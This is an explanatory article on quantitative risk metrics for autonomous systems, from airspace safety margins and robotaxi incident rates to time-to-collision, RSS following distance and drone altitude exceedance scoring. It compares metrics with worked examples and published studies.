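# Quantitative risk metrics for autonomous systems: measuring how far safety margins are exceeded

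## What a safety margin is and what a risk metric must state

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Designers and regulators set limits on those actions. A quantitative risk metric is a number that describes how often a system crosses such limits, how far past them it goes, or how much harm results or could have resulted. Engineers developed most of these metrics for aircraft and road vehicles, which have the longest records.

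A robotaxi, which is a taxi with no driver, must not enter freeway lanes that a work crew has closed, among other limits. A delivery drone must stay below a permitted height and clear of buildings and other aircraft. An AI agent working in software is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use accounts. It might be forbidden to delete anything outside a certain folder or to spend more than a set sum. For all three systems, somebody has to set the limits, record when the system crosses one and work out how much the crossing matters.

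### Harm, hazard and the limit

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares a few industry standards that give vehicle engineers their vocabulary. In ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, harm means physical injury or damage to people, and a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, because a car can behave dangerously even when every part works. Both define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. UL 4600, which is specific to autonomous vehicles, uses losses instead of harm, and includes property damage and animal deaths among them.

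The choice of definition changes the numbers. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, without definitive evidence that the interference had injured anyone. Under the narrow definition, a car that stalls in front of a fire engine adds nothing to the total harm. Koopman and Widen still treat the stall as a safety problem because the delay puts people elsewhere at risk.

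A safety limit is the value of a measured quantity beyond which a state carries unacceptable risk, such as 5 nautical miles between two aircraft en route or $500 of spending by an AI agent. The safety margin is the distance between the current value and that limit. An exceedance is an event in which the system crosses the limit. Its depth is how far past the limit the system went, and its duration is how long it stayed there. Exposure is the amount of operation over which an analyst counts events, measured in miles, flight hours, encounters or tasks.

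Limits also apply to a system's surroundings. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer intends the system to operate, such as places, speeds, weather and time of day. A human pilot uses judgement to keep an aircraft out of a storm, but a driverless car has no such person on board. Koopman and Widen argue that the car therefore has to enforce the boundary itself, by refusing a trip in bad conditions or responding acceptably to a downpour that was not forecast. Leaving the domain is thus an exceedance in its own right. It is hard to log because the software that fails to detect the boundary may also keep the record.

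### NASA's margin and its floor at zero

Daigle, Roychoudhury and colleagues, in *Real-Time Prediction of Safety Margins in the National Airspace*, gave the margin an exact form for a NASA system that monitors air traffic. They start from the state x, which holds the condition of every aircraft and weather system in the region. For each unwanted event, such as two aircraft coming too close, they define a set X of unsafe states. A function m converts a state into the quantities that matter for that event, here the separation between the two aircraft. The margin is the distance from the current measurement to the nearest unsafe one:

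margin(x) = min { distance between m(x) and m(y), for all y in X }

If two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart and are 8 apart, their margin is 3 nautical miles, or 60% of the limit. Daigle and colleagues cap this percentage at 100%, which the pair would reach at 10 nautical miles, and assign 0% to every state inside the unsafe region.

That zero follows from the definition, because once the aircraft are too close, the current state is itself in X and the distance to the nearest unsafe state is zero. Pairs 4 and 0.5 nautical miles apart therefore both score 0%. This matters little to a controller who wants warning before a limit is crossed, but it makes the formula useless for describing how badly a limit was broken. A signed measure, which subtracts the limit and lets the result go negative, would give −20% and −90%.

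However, the sign has to match whether the event occurred, and the NASA paper's formula for loss of separation can give the wrong sign. It computes one ratio for horizontal distance and another for vertical distance (with a limit of 1,000 feet), then takes the smaller. But a loss of separation requires both distances to be under their limits at once. If two aircraft are at the same altitude and 8 nautical miles apart, the horizontal ratio is 60% and the vertical ratio is −100%, so the formula returns −100% even though their separation is legal. Taking the larger ratio gives the correct value of 60%.

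Averaging also hides exceedances. Daigle and colleagues summarise a region by the mean margin over all pairs of aircraft. Fifty aircraft form 1,225 pairs, so if one pair is inside the limit and the others are at the cap, the mean is still 99.9%. They also plot the minimum, which dropped during particular events in their data from around San Francisco's airport while the mean stayed high.

### Indicators before harm and counts after it

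A safety margin is a leading indicator because an analyst can measure it before anyone gets hurt. A lagging indicator measures the harm itself, such as crashes, injuries, deaths or repair costs. The distinction comes from workplace safety. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study that Uber's self-driving unit requested, applied it to driverless cars. Its leading measures include traffic infractions, sudden braking and disengagements, when a human takes over from the automation.

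Leading indicators are useful because infractions happen far more often than deaths, so a usable rate emerges after fewer miles. But their link to harm has to be demonstrated. Human drivers with more infractions go on to have more crashes, and failures to yield are among the strongest predictors. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues assume that this could carry over to automated cars but warn that it might not. They trust disengagements less. A safety driver who knows that each takeover counts against the company has a reason to hesitate, which would lower the count and increase the danger. California still collects these figures. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reported more than 9 million test miles in a year, along with data on safety drivers taking control.

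The two kinds of indicator conflicted in a November 2026 dispute over Waymo's robotaxis. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. The DMV cited that event, a separate incident involving highway patrol cars, and what it called "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo answered that the construction-site incidents had caused no collision or injury. It also had a strong record on lagging indicators. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures of 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than comparable human drivers,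 over more than 270 million driverless miles.

These numbers are consistent. The 82% averages over every kind of road, and Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in California only since November 2025, so freeway work zones are probably a very small share of the 270 million miles. A fleet could handle closures badly and still keep that average. Three entries without a collision also do not show how often such entries would end in an injury. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a study of how a British regulator could track automated vehicles, concludes that a single measure from crash statistics is not enough and that regulators need both leading and lagging indicators.

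### How often, how far, how long, how harmful

Suppose one pair of aircraft drifts to 4.9 nautical miles apart for five seconds, and another closes to half a mile and stays there for two minutes. A log of exceedances records one event for each. A full account has to include how often the system crosses the limit, how far past it goes, how long it stays there, and how much harm results or is likely to result. In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) makes a similar demand for control engineering, where the system uses the risk figure to plan its path. She asks for metrics that combine space and time, cover both instantaneous and long-term risk, and include uncertainty.

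Public records usually give a partial answer to the first question and almost none to the others. In June 2026 Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars with the fifth generation of its driving software, because they could drive into freeway construction zones. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the recall notice, which describes one entry into a construction zone on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. The notice also mentions other events beyond these thirteen, without giving their number. The cars travelled at freeway speed and there were no reported injuries. The account omits the distance each car covered inside the closure, the time it spent there and how close it came to a worker. These quantities are needed to distinguish a car that clipped a cone from one that nearly killed someone.

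### What has to accompany the number

A count of safety violations cannot be interpreted unless the operator also states the event, the limit, the exposure, the conditions, the system version and the uncertainty. Suppose a drone operator reports 12 violations for the year. The count means something different if these are crossings of a height ceiling than if they are flights too close to people. If the operator had set its height alarm at 110 metres instead of 120, the same flights might have produced 40 violations. Over 1,000 flight hours, 12 violations is a rate of 12 per thousand hours, but over 100,000 hours it is 0.12. All 12 may have happened in strong wind, or 11 of them before a software update in March. If violations arrive independently at a steady rate, a count of 12 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from about 6 to 21 a year.

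Fraade-Blanar and colleagues make the same distinction between a measure and a metric. "Crashes with severe injury" is a concept, which they call a measure, and it becomes a metric when someone specifies a grade on a medical injury scale and a number of vehicle miles. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what an evaluator measured, over what exposure and in which conditions. The contract also covers who recorded the events and how, because two companies with different sensors and reporting rules can produce different counts from identical driving. Lin and colleagues think the same questions apply to autonomous software agents, though they have worked out the argument only for cars.

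Researchers can easily change the limits they measure against. Daigle and colleagues used a larger separation between aircraft than the real standard to get enough events for a demonstration. For weather, they reduced the usual distance from 20 nautical miles to 5. Both choices were reasonable for a demonstration, but they mean the resulting counts can't be meaningfully compared with those of other researchers.

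Adjusting for exposure can reverse a trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 automated driving incidents in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold over the same period, so the rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Someone planning hospital capacity needs the total, while someone choosing a taxi needs the rate. The rate also depends on which miles are counted. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Passenger injuries per mile driven are therefore little more than half the rate per mile with a passenger aboard.

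A risk metric must state the driving conditions because crash risk per mile depends on them. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that three miles of rural road at midnight carry a different crash risk from three miles of city centre at rush hour. A comparison that mixes such miles favours whichever vehicle had the easier route.

The system version is the item most often left out. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may have been driven by a version that no longer exists. No way of counting miles fully solves this, because an analyst who restarts the count at every update never gathers enough of them, while never restarting it mixes several systems into one rate.

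Uncertainty is often larger than a simple formula suggests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that autonomous-vehicle incidents are rising slightly in number and falling per mile, but neither trend is statistically distinguishable from no change. Clustering adds to the uncertainty, because cars that run the same software and meet similar closures on the same day are likely to fail together. Waymo's thirteen listed entries fell on three dates, so they may be worth little more than three independent observations for estimating a rate.

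### Figures from operation and figures from models

The metrics discussed so far are operational, meaning that analysts compute them from records of a system in real use. A modelled metric comes from a simulation, a fault tree or another representation of the system and its surroundings. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a common way to compute one. For each scenario in the operational design domain, analysts multiply the scenario's frequency, the probability of a crash in it and the severity of that crash, then add up the products. A regulator can compare the total with a target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm per unit of exposure.

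A hypothetical example shows how the two work together. Suppose a car encounters a lane closure once every 500 miles, a simulation has it enter one closure in 10,000 by mistake, and one in 20 of those entries injures somebody. The modelled risk is 1/500 × 1/10,000 × 1/20, or 0.01 injuries per million miles. Now suppose the simulated cones are easier to recognise than real ones, and the true error rate is ten times higher. Over 10 million miles the car encounters 20,000 closures, and the expected number of injuries is 1 instead of 0.1. Nobody could detect that difference from injury records, but the expected number of mistaken entries is 20 instead of 2, which would be obvious over the same mileage.

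Operational records alone are not enough because severe harm is rare. Lin and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a difference in safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Models can supply unlimited miles, but repeated runs do not make a model accurate. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that a simulation could return the same crash rate 5,000 times in a row and still have little relation to the rate on public roads. Many studies have compared simulated with real driving, but mostly through coarse outcomes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews such work and lists 26 studies that report collision or crash rates but only 3 that report safety distances or near misses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes continued checks after release, using field monitoring to detect departures from the modelled behaviour of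 both the car and its environment.

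## Choosing a measure for a single encounter: distance, time or braking

Analysts must choose the quantity that a limit applies to before they can count exceedances. Regulators chose distance for aircraft en route. Distance alone works badly on roads, because a 10-metre gap is ample in a car park and dangerous on a motorway, so engineers have also developed measures based on time and braking effort. These are surrogate measures, which analysts record in ordinary operation and use in place of accidents.

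Two encounters show how much the measures can differ. In case A, two cars drive in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 10 metres apart. In case B, a car rolls at 2 m/s towards a parked car 2 metres ahead. Most drivers would call case A more dangerous. Time to collision, among the most widely used measures, rates B as urgent and A as free of risk.

### Measures built on simple motion

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users touch if both keep their present speed and direction. For a car at speed v₁ that follows another at speed v₂ across a gap d:

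TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) if v₁ is greater than v₂, and infinite otherwise

The formula assumes constant velocity, so it misses danger that comes from a change in velocity. In case A the speeds are equal, so TTC is infinite, although the follower has almost no room if the lead car brakes. TTC can also overstate danger. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at intersections, notes that TTC may raise false alarms when a driver is already taking evasive action.

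*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a merge in which one car slowed to let another in. A two-dimensional version of time to collision (TTC) fell to its lowest value, 1.64 seconds, when the conflict was nearly over. At that point, an additional relative acceleration of only 0.07 m/s² would have prevented contact. The measure jumped to infinity once the projected paths no longer met.

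A modified TTC takes acceleration into account. Como (2022) lists it as a candidate in *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework*, a dissertation on metrics for automated vehicles. It is the time t that satisfies d = Δv·t + ½Δa·t², where Δv and Δa are the follower's speed and acceleration minus the lead car's. If the lead car in case A brakes at 8 m/s², the modified TTC immediately drops from infinity to 1.6 seconds. It stays infinite until the braking starts, so it gives no warning while the follower could still leave a longer gap.

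Time headway is the time the follower takes to cover the gap at its current speed, d / v₁. (Many analysts measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of the lead car.) It assumes only that the follower holds its speed. In Case A the headway is half a second, which is very short, so it shows a risk that TTC does not. But the formula does not include the lead car's speed, so a car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a lorry, has a headway of 2 seconds whether the lorry is moving at the same speed or standing still.

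Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to paths that cross. If one road user leaves the shared area at time t₁ and the other arrives at t₂, then PET = t₂ − t₁. *PRISA* (2026), a study of roadside laser sensors, recommends TTC for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing ones. PET uses observed times rather than projected motion, so it can't be calculated until the second road user arrives, which is too late for a warning.

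PET also fails to identify some near misses. Suppose a car brakes hard and stops a metre short of a cyclist, and the driver then waits three seconds after the cyclist has gone before driving on. PET is more than three seconds, as it would be for an uneventful crossing. Predicted versions of PET exist, but Cheng and colleagues found that one of them, time advantage, tends to fall close to zero in low-risk crossings.

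Required deceleration is the braking that would just prevent a collision:

required deceleration = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d), if v₁ is greater than v₂

Required deceleration separates encounters that TTC treats as equal. A car closing at 2 m/s from 4 metres away and one closing at 20 m/s from 40 metres away both have a TTC of 2 seconds, but the first needs 0.5 m/s² of braking and the second needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking. The formula assumes that the lead car holds its speed, so it gives zero for Case A. It also assumes that the follower brakes immediately, at a constant rate and in a straight line. It gives 1 m/s² for Case B, but a driver who takes half a second to react uses half the gap and then needs 2 m/s².

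Ships and aircraft meet at all angles, so navigators use the closest point of approach. Let r be the position of the other craft relative to one's own, and w its relative velocity. If both hold course and speed, the time and distance of closest approach are:

t = −(r · w) / |w|²

distance = |r + w·t|

Suppose one aircraft flies north at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Another is 10 miles east and 6 miles north of it, flying west at the same speed. They are 11.7 miles apart and will be closest in one minute, at 2.8 miles. If the limit is 5 miles, they will cross it after 38 seconds. The time to closest approach therefore overstates the time left before an exceedance.

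The forecast fails as soon as either craft turns. It also fails when the relative velocity is near zero, as in case A, because the formula for t then divides by a number close to zero, and a slight error in measured speed can change the predicted meeting time by minutes.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

TTC, required deceleration and the closest point of approach all miss case A because they assume that the lead car will not brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead assumes that the lead car may brake as hard as it can at any moment, and requires the follower to keep enough room to stop behind it.

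The required distance follows from adding up what each car travels. The lead car, braking at its maximum rate b_max, covers v₂² / (2·b_max) before it stops. The follower needs a response time ρ before it brakes. RSS allows for the possibility that it is speeding up during that time, at a rate of up to a_max, so it covers v₁ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + a_max·ρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder, and covers at most (v₁ + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min). To avoid a collision, the follower's total must not exceed the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance. The smallest safe gap is therefore:

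d_min = v₁ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v₁ + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v₂² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², the terms for case A are 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or 62.6 metres in total. The actual gap is 10 metres.

Most of the distance comes from the difference between the two braking rates. The value b_min is the least braking that the follower must apply in an emergency, which may be well below what its brakes can deliver. A low value spares passengers and the traffic behind from violent stops, but it lengthens the required gap. With these values, the rule is strict enough that a driver keeping the common two-second gap at 20 m/s, which is 40 metres, would still violate it.

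RSS has a matching formula for sideways distance, and it treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. A violation does not prove that the follower drove badly, since another car may have cut in ahead of it. Como's list therefore has a separate metric for the response, which measures whether the car kept its acceleration within set bounds after the violation began.

Here are all the measures for the two cases:

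| Measure | Case A: both at 20 m/s, 10 m apart | Case B: 2 m/s, parked car 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | infinite | 1 s |
| Time headway | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.5 s, for any point on the shared path | none, as the parked car never leaves |
| Required deceleration | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| Closest approach | stays at 10 m, with no defined time | contact in 1 s |
| RSS distance | 62.6 m needed, 10 m available | 6.6 m needed, 2 m available |

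In both cases, the follower is closer than RSS allows. It has 16% of the required distance in case A and 30% in case B, so the ratio at least ranks case A as more dangerous, as most drivers would.

Nothing in the table measures how severe a crash would be. Suppose the lead car in case A brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does the same one second later. They collide after 1.75 seconds with a speed difference of 8 m/s. In case B, a driver who does nothing hits the parked car at 2 m/s. For cars of equal weight, impact energy grows with the square of the speed difference, so the crash in case A has 16 times as much energy. An analyst who wants to include severity has to estimate the impact speed separately.

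### Which measures give warning

The formulas show where each measure should fail, but recorded encounters are needed to show how much those failures matter in traffic. The question is important because common benchmarks for driving software, including nuPlan and NAVSIM, rely on TTC, as Cheng and colleagues note. Choosing an alarm threshold is also difficult. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, notes that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely and that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for danger, except at the very lowest values.

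Cheng and colleagues compared six existing measures with their own, evasive acceleration. This is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would keep two road users from touching. They used 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 conflicts that ended without a crash, recorded in Germany, China and the United States. For each measure they set the alarm threshold so that a fixed share of the harmless conflicts would trigger it, then replayed the crashes. An alarm counted only if it stayed on until impact. The median warning times for five of the measures were:

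| Measure | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Two-dimensional required deceleration | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

The percentages refer to conflicts, so their meaning for a driver depends on how often conflicts occur. In the city recordings, an alarm would sound about every 4 minutes at the 10% setting and still every 77 minutes at 0.5%.

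The largest gain in the table comes from treating the encounter in two dimensions, which helps both TTC and required deceleration. The further gain from evasive acceleration is probably real, but its size is less certain. The crashes came from a database of reconstructions and the harmless conflicts from recordings of ordinary traffic, so some of the contrast may reflect the different data sources. Like TTC, evasive acceleration can't detect danger when the projected motion of the two cars contains no collision, so its value in case A is zero.

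*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can catch case A. It trains a neural network on ordinary driving to learn what gaps people keep in given circumstances, then scores a gap by how unusual it is. If only one gap in 1,000 is smaller in the same circumstances, the gap has an even chance of being the smallest among 693 observations. Its score is the base-10 logarithm of 693, about 2.8. A median gap scores zero.

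In tests on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, a basic version gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds. The area under its precision-recall curve, a summary of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.9. These results mostly concern near-crashes, which made up 94% of the 4,875 events prepared for testing. The people who labelled the recordings counted an encounter as a near-crash if they judged that it required a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

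Scoring by rarity can also misjudge risk, because an unusual gap can be safe and a common one dangerous (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*). On a road where everyone tailgates, the gap in case A would score as normal.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the measures keep their accuracy on new data. They worked with two American projects that had fitted recording equipment to participants' cars. From the smaller one, the 100-Car study, they took 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences. They then repeated the test on crashes from SHRP2, a much larger project. Their own score came from a network trained on pairs of moments, one more dangerous than the other. For alarm settings that catch at least 90% of the dangerous events, their results imply these average false-alarm rates:

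| Measure | 100-Car | SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 20% | 48% |
| Time advantage | 16% | 56% |
| Jiao and colleagues' spacing score | 17% | 24% |
| Li and colleagues' trained score | 3% | 14% |

The simple formulas performed reasonably well on the first dataset but poorly on the second. The spacing score did much better on the second, though it may have had an advantage because Jiao and colleagues trained some versions of it on ordinary driving from SHRP2.

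Even the best of these rates would produce mostly false alarms in traffic where danger is rare. In the 100-Car test, 58% of the sequences were dangerous, so an alarm that went off at random would have been right 58% of the time. If only one encounter in 1,000 were dangerous, an alarm that caught 90% of the dangerous encounters and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest would sound about 31 times per 1,000 encounters, and about 30 of those alarms would be false. The test was also easier than real traffic because Li and colleagues left out safe sequences with braking above 1.5 m/s², which are the ones most likely to cause a false alarm.

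*iPrism* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest increase in warning time, with lead times up to 4.9 times longer for its Safety-Threat Indicator. The indicator measures the share of a car's escape routes that other vehicles block. If traffic rules out three quarters of the area the car could safely reach in the next few seconds on an empty road, the indicator is 0.75.

The test covered 4,810 simulated scenarios of five kinds, one of which produced no crashes involving the test car. Across the other four, the indicator was above zero for an average of 3.69 seconds before the crash, 4.4 times the average of 0.83 seconds for TTC. The factor of 4.9 comes from comparing the indicator with a less familiar measure, which estimates how much a car's plan would change if its view of other vehicles were imperfect. That measure averaged 0.75 seconds. A second version of it, trained on fewer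 kinds of scenario, averaged 1.19 seconds, which would reduce the factor to 3.1.

The averages also hide a large difference between scenarios. When a car cut in from the next lane, TTC gave no warning, because that car was not yet in the path ahead. The new indicator gave 2.9 seconds of warning in one kind of cut-in and 8.4 in the other. But when the car ahead slowed down, which is the situation TTC's formula describes, TTC gave 3.3 seconds and the new indicator 2.2.

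The method of this comparison favors long lead times, because Cui and colleagues counted any risk above zero and did not penalize false alarms. A measure that never reached zero would therefore have scored best. They also computed the indicator from the true future paths of the other vehicles, which a car on the road cannot know. The result is good evidence that TTC misses cut-ins, but it does not show that a working alarm would sound 4.9 times earlier.

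Lead times from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. Two-dimensional TTC gave a lead time of 3.3 seconds on the 100-Car data and 1.8 seconds on SHRP2, while Cheng and colleagues found between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Li and colleagues measured from the first alarm in a sequence, even if it later lapsed, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured only from the final, unbroken alarm.

### How a violation can appear or disappear

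Standards bodies have tried to standardize these measures. Much of the American work began at Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, whose list of metrics Como's dissertation develops. The central event is a minimum safe distance violation, which occurs when the actual distance is smaller than a formula such as RSS requires. Engineers have also called it a minimum safety envelope violation and a minimum distance safety envelope violation. An outside observer can detect it from positions and speeds alone, so a regulator with a roadside camera would not need data from the car's software. *Evaluation of Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics for Automated Vehicles* (Jammula, Wishart and Yang, 2022) calculated envelope metrics this way from video of real cars following one another.

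A national list of metrics followed in August 2025, when SAE, an engineering society that sets many vehicle standards, published the recommended practice *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). It defines the metrics and explains their use but recommends no values for the parameters or thresholds, so whoever applies the metrics has to choose values until a regulator or common practice supplies them. Similarly, standard 2846, which the standards body IEEE published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to cover, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but doesn't set their values.

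That freedom can change whether a gap counts as a violation. In case A, the parameters used above require 62.6 metres, so the 10-metre gap is 52.6 metres too short. If the follower commits to braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance falls to 29.6 metres. If it also responds in a tenth of a second, the required distance is 2.8 metres and the gap is sufficient. *GENESIS-RL* (2024), a paper on generating difficult tests for driving software, uses a simplified RSS formula with no response time and equal braking for both cars, which gives a required distance of zero for any two cars at the same speed.

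Some of these changes may be justified, since software can respond faster than a person and a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at 8 m/s². But readers cannot tell from the count of violations whether a company chose its values because the car can achieve them or because they make the count smaller.

Errors in perception have a similar effect. Suppose the gap is 60 metres, again with both cars at 20 m/s, so that the follower is 2.6 metres short of the RSS distance. If its software reads its own speed as 19 m/s, the required distance drops to 56 metres and the software logs no violation. A 5% error in speed thus produces an 11% error in distance. Como's list includes a metric for this, the minimum safety envelope calculation error, which is the difference between the car's calculated distance and the true required distance, divided by the true required distance.

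Errors can also create violations. If a tracker calculates closing speed from two positions taken a tenth of a second apart, each wrong by up to 20 centimetres, the speed could be wrong by 4 m/s. In case A, this would produce a TTC of 2.5 seconds between cars that are not closing at all. Smoothing over several readings removes most such errors but delays the response to real braking. An undetected object is worse, because it leaves no violation in the car's own log, however close the car came to it.

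Checking against an outside record helps, but that record has its own errors. *PRISA* describes the raw output of roadside sensors as noisy, fragmented and incomplete. Jiao and colleagues reconstructed vehicle paths from SHRP2's recordings and warn that their small reconstruction errors show agreement with the original sensors, not necessarily with what happened on the road.

The main argument for fixing the parameters is that it makes results comparable. Como argues that a measure of safety should work across manufacturers and, where possible, for human drivers as well. He also cites a draft from an SAE task force, which lists transparency and minimal subjectivity among the qualities of a good envelope metric. If each company sets its own response time, any of them can improve its record by changing that value. Defenders of fixed values can also reply that the required distance is more like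 a speed limit than a forecast of a crash, since it is set in advance and anyone can check it.

This is a strong argument for ranking fleets on similar roads, but it weakens as conditions change. On a slippery road where a car can brake at only 2 m/s², a fixed b_min of 4 would assume the follower can brake twice as hard as it can. In case A, correcting that value would add another 66 metres to the required distance, or somewhat less once the lead car's weaker braking is included. Como himself cautions that driving behaviour varies widely between places and operating conditions.

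A reasonable compromise is to fix one public set of values for each kind of road and weather, and to report the violation count under that set, a stricter one and a looser one. Operators should keep the recorded positions and speeds along with the count so that others can recalculate it with different values.

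## Measuring how deeply and how long a limit was broken

After choosing a measure and a limit, an analyst still has to decide how to score each crossing, and that decision can change which of two crossings looks worse. Suppose two drones have the same height ceiling of 120 metres. Drone A drifts up to 123 metres and stays there for a minute. A gust throws drone B up to 150 metres. Drone B rises and falls at a steady rate and is back under the ceiling four seconds after crossing it.

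| Score | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | yes | yes |
| Greatest depth | 3 m | 30 m |
| Greatest depth as a share of the limit | 2.5% | 25% |
| Duration | 60 s | 4 s |
| Depth added up over time | 180 metre-seconds | 60 metre-seconds |

The last row is the area between the ceiling and the drone's path on a plot of height against time. This area is three times as large for A as for B, even though B's greatest depth is ten times A's. Which measure to use depends on what the ceiling is for. If helicopters fly at 140 metres and above, only B could have hit one. If a low aircraft might pass just over the ceiling at any moment, A was in its way for fifteen times as long as B.

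### Well clear and near mid-air collisions

Engineers have worked out these scores most fully for unmanned aircraft that share the sky with crewed ones. American flight rules tell a pilot to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but give no distance. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to judge, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other traffic and steers around it, and the system needs numbers. RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, supplied them in a standard called DO-365. As Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, summarise it, two aircraft en route have lost well clear when three conditions hold at once:

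- They will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally if both keep their course and speed.
- Their vertical separation is 450 feet or less.
- A quantity called modified tau is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau is roughly the time until the aircraft are close. Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, give the formula. For a horizontal range r and a closing speed c:

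τ = (r² − 4,000²) / (r · c) if r is greater than 4,000 feet, and zero otherwise

At a closing speed of 500 feet per second (about 300 knots), tau falls to 35 seconds when the aircraft are still 18,400 feet (3 nautical miles) apart. It reaches zero at 4,000 feet, about eight seconds before they pass. A loss of well clear is therefore based partly on a forecast, so it can begin and end without the aircraft ever coming near each other.

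The volume is larger than its collision-risk target required. Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019), a briefing from an MIT research centre, gives the target as fewer than 5% of violations leading to a near mid-air collision, and the chosen volume achieved 2.2%. A major reason for the extra room was to avoid setting off collision alarms in the other aircraft.

The standard has smaller volumes for other situations. For aircraft that do not broadcast their position, NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compared four candidates. If neither aircraft manoeuvred, between 3.7% and 6.9% of violations led to a near mid-air collision, depending on the candidate. Serres and colleagues list one of the four, a cylinder of 2,200 feet by 450 feet with no time condition, as the volume in force, and another of 1,500 feet by 450 feet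 for use near airports. Two aircraft that pass 2,000 feet apart at the same height are halfway into the standard's 4,000-foot volume, 9% of the way into the 2,200-foot volume and outside the 1,500-foot volume. Because the two avoidance systems it compared were built to different standards, *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) counted losses of separation at both 4,000 and 2,000 feet.

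In simulations, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Analysts use it as a stand-in for a collision so that they can treat each aircraft as a point. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the chance that an NMAC is also a collision at less than one in ten.

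Sources disagree about where these dimensions came from. Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*, trace both numbers to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study group that used pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses in 1968. The group's findings appeared in the FAA's *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969). But Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, found from historical documents that the group used a single distance of 500 feet, with no separate vertical limit, so the pilots' reports can explain at most the 500 feet. The cylinder dates from a 1983 safety study of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. People who had worked on TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that aircraft size was a main consideration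 and the rounding of altimeter readings a minor one.

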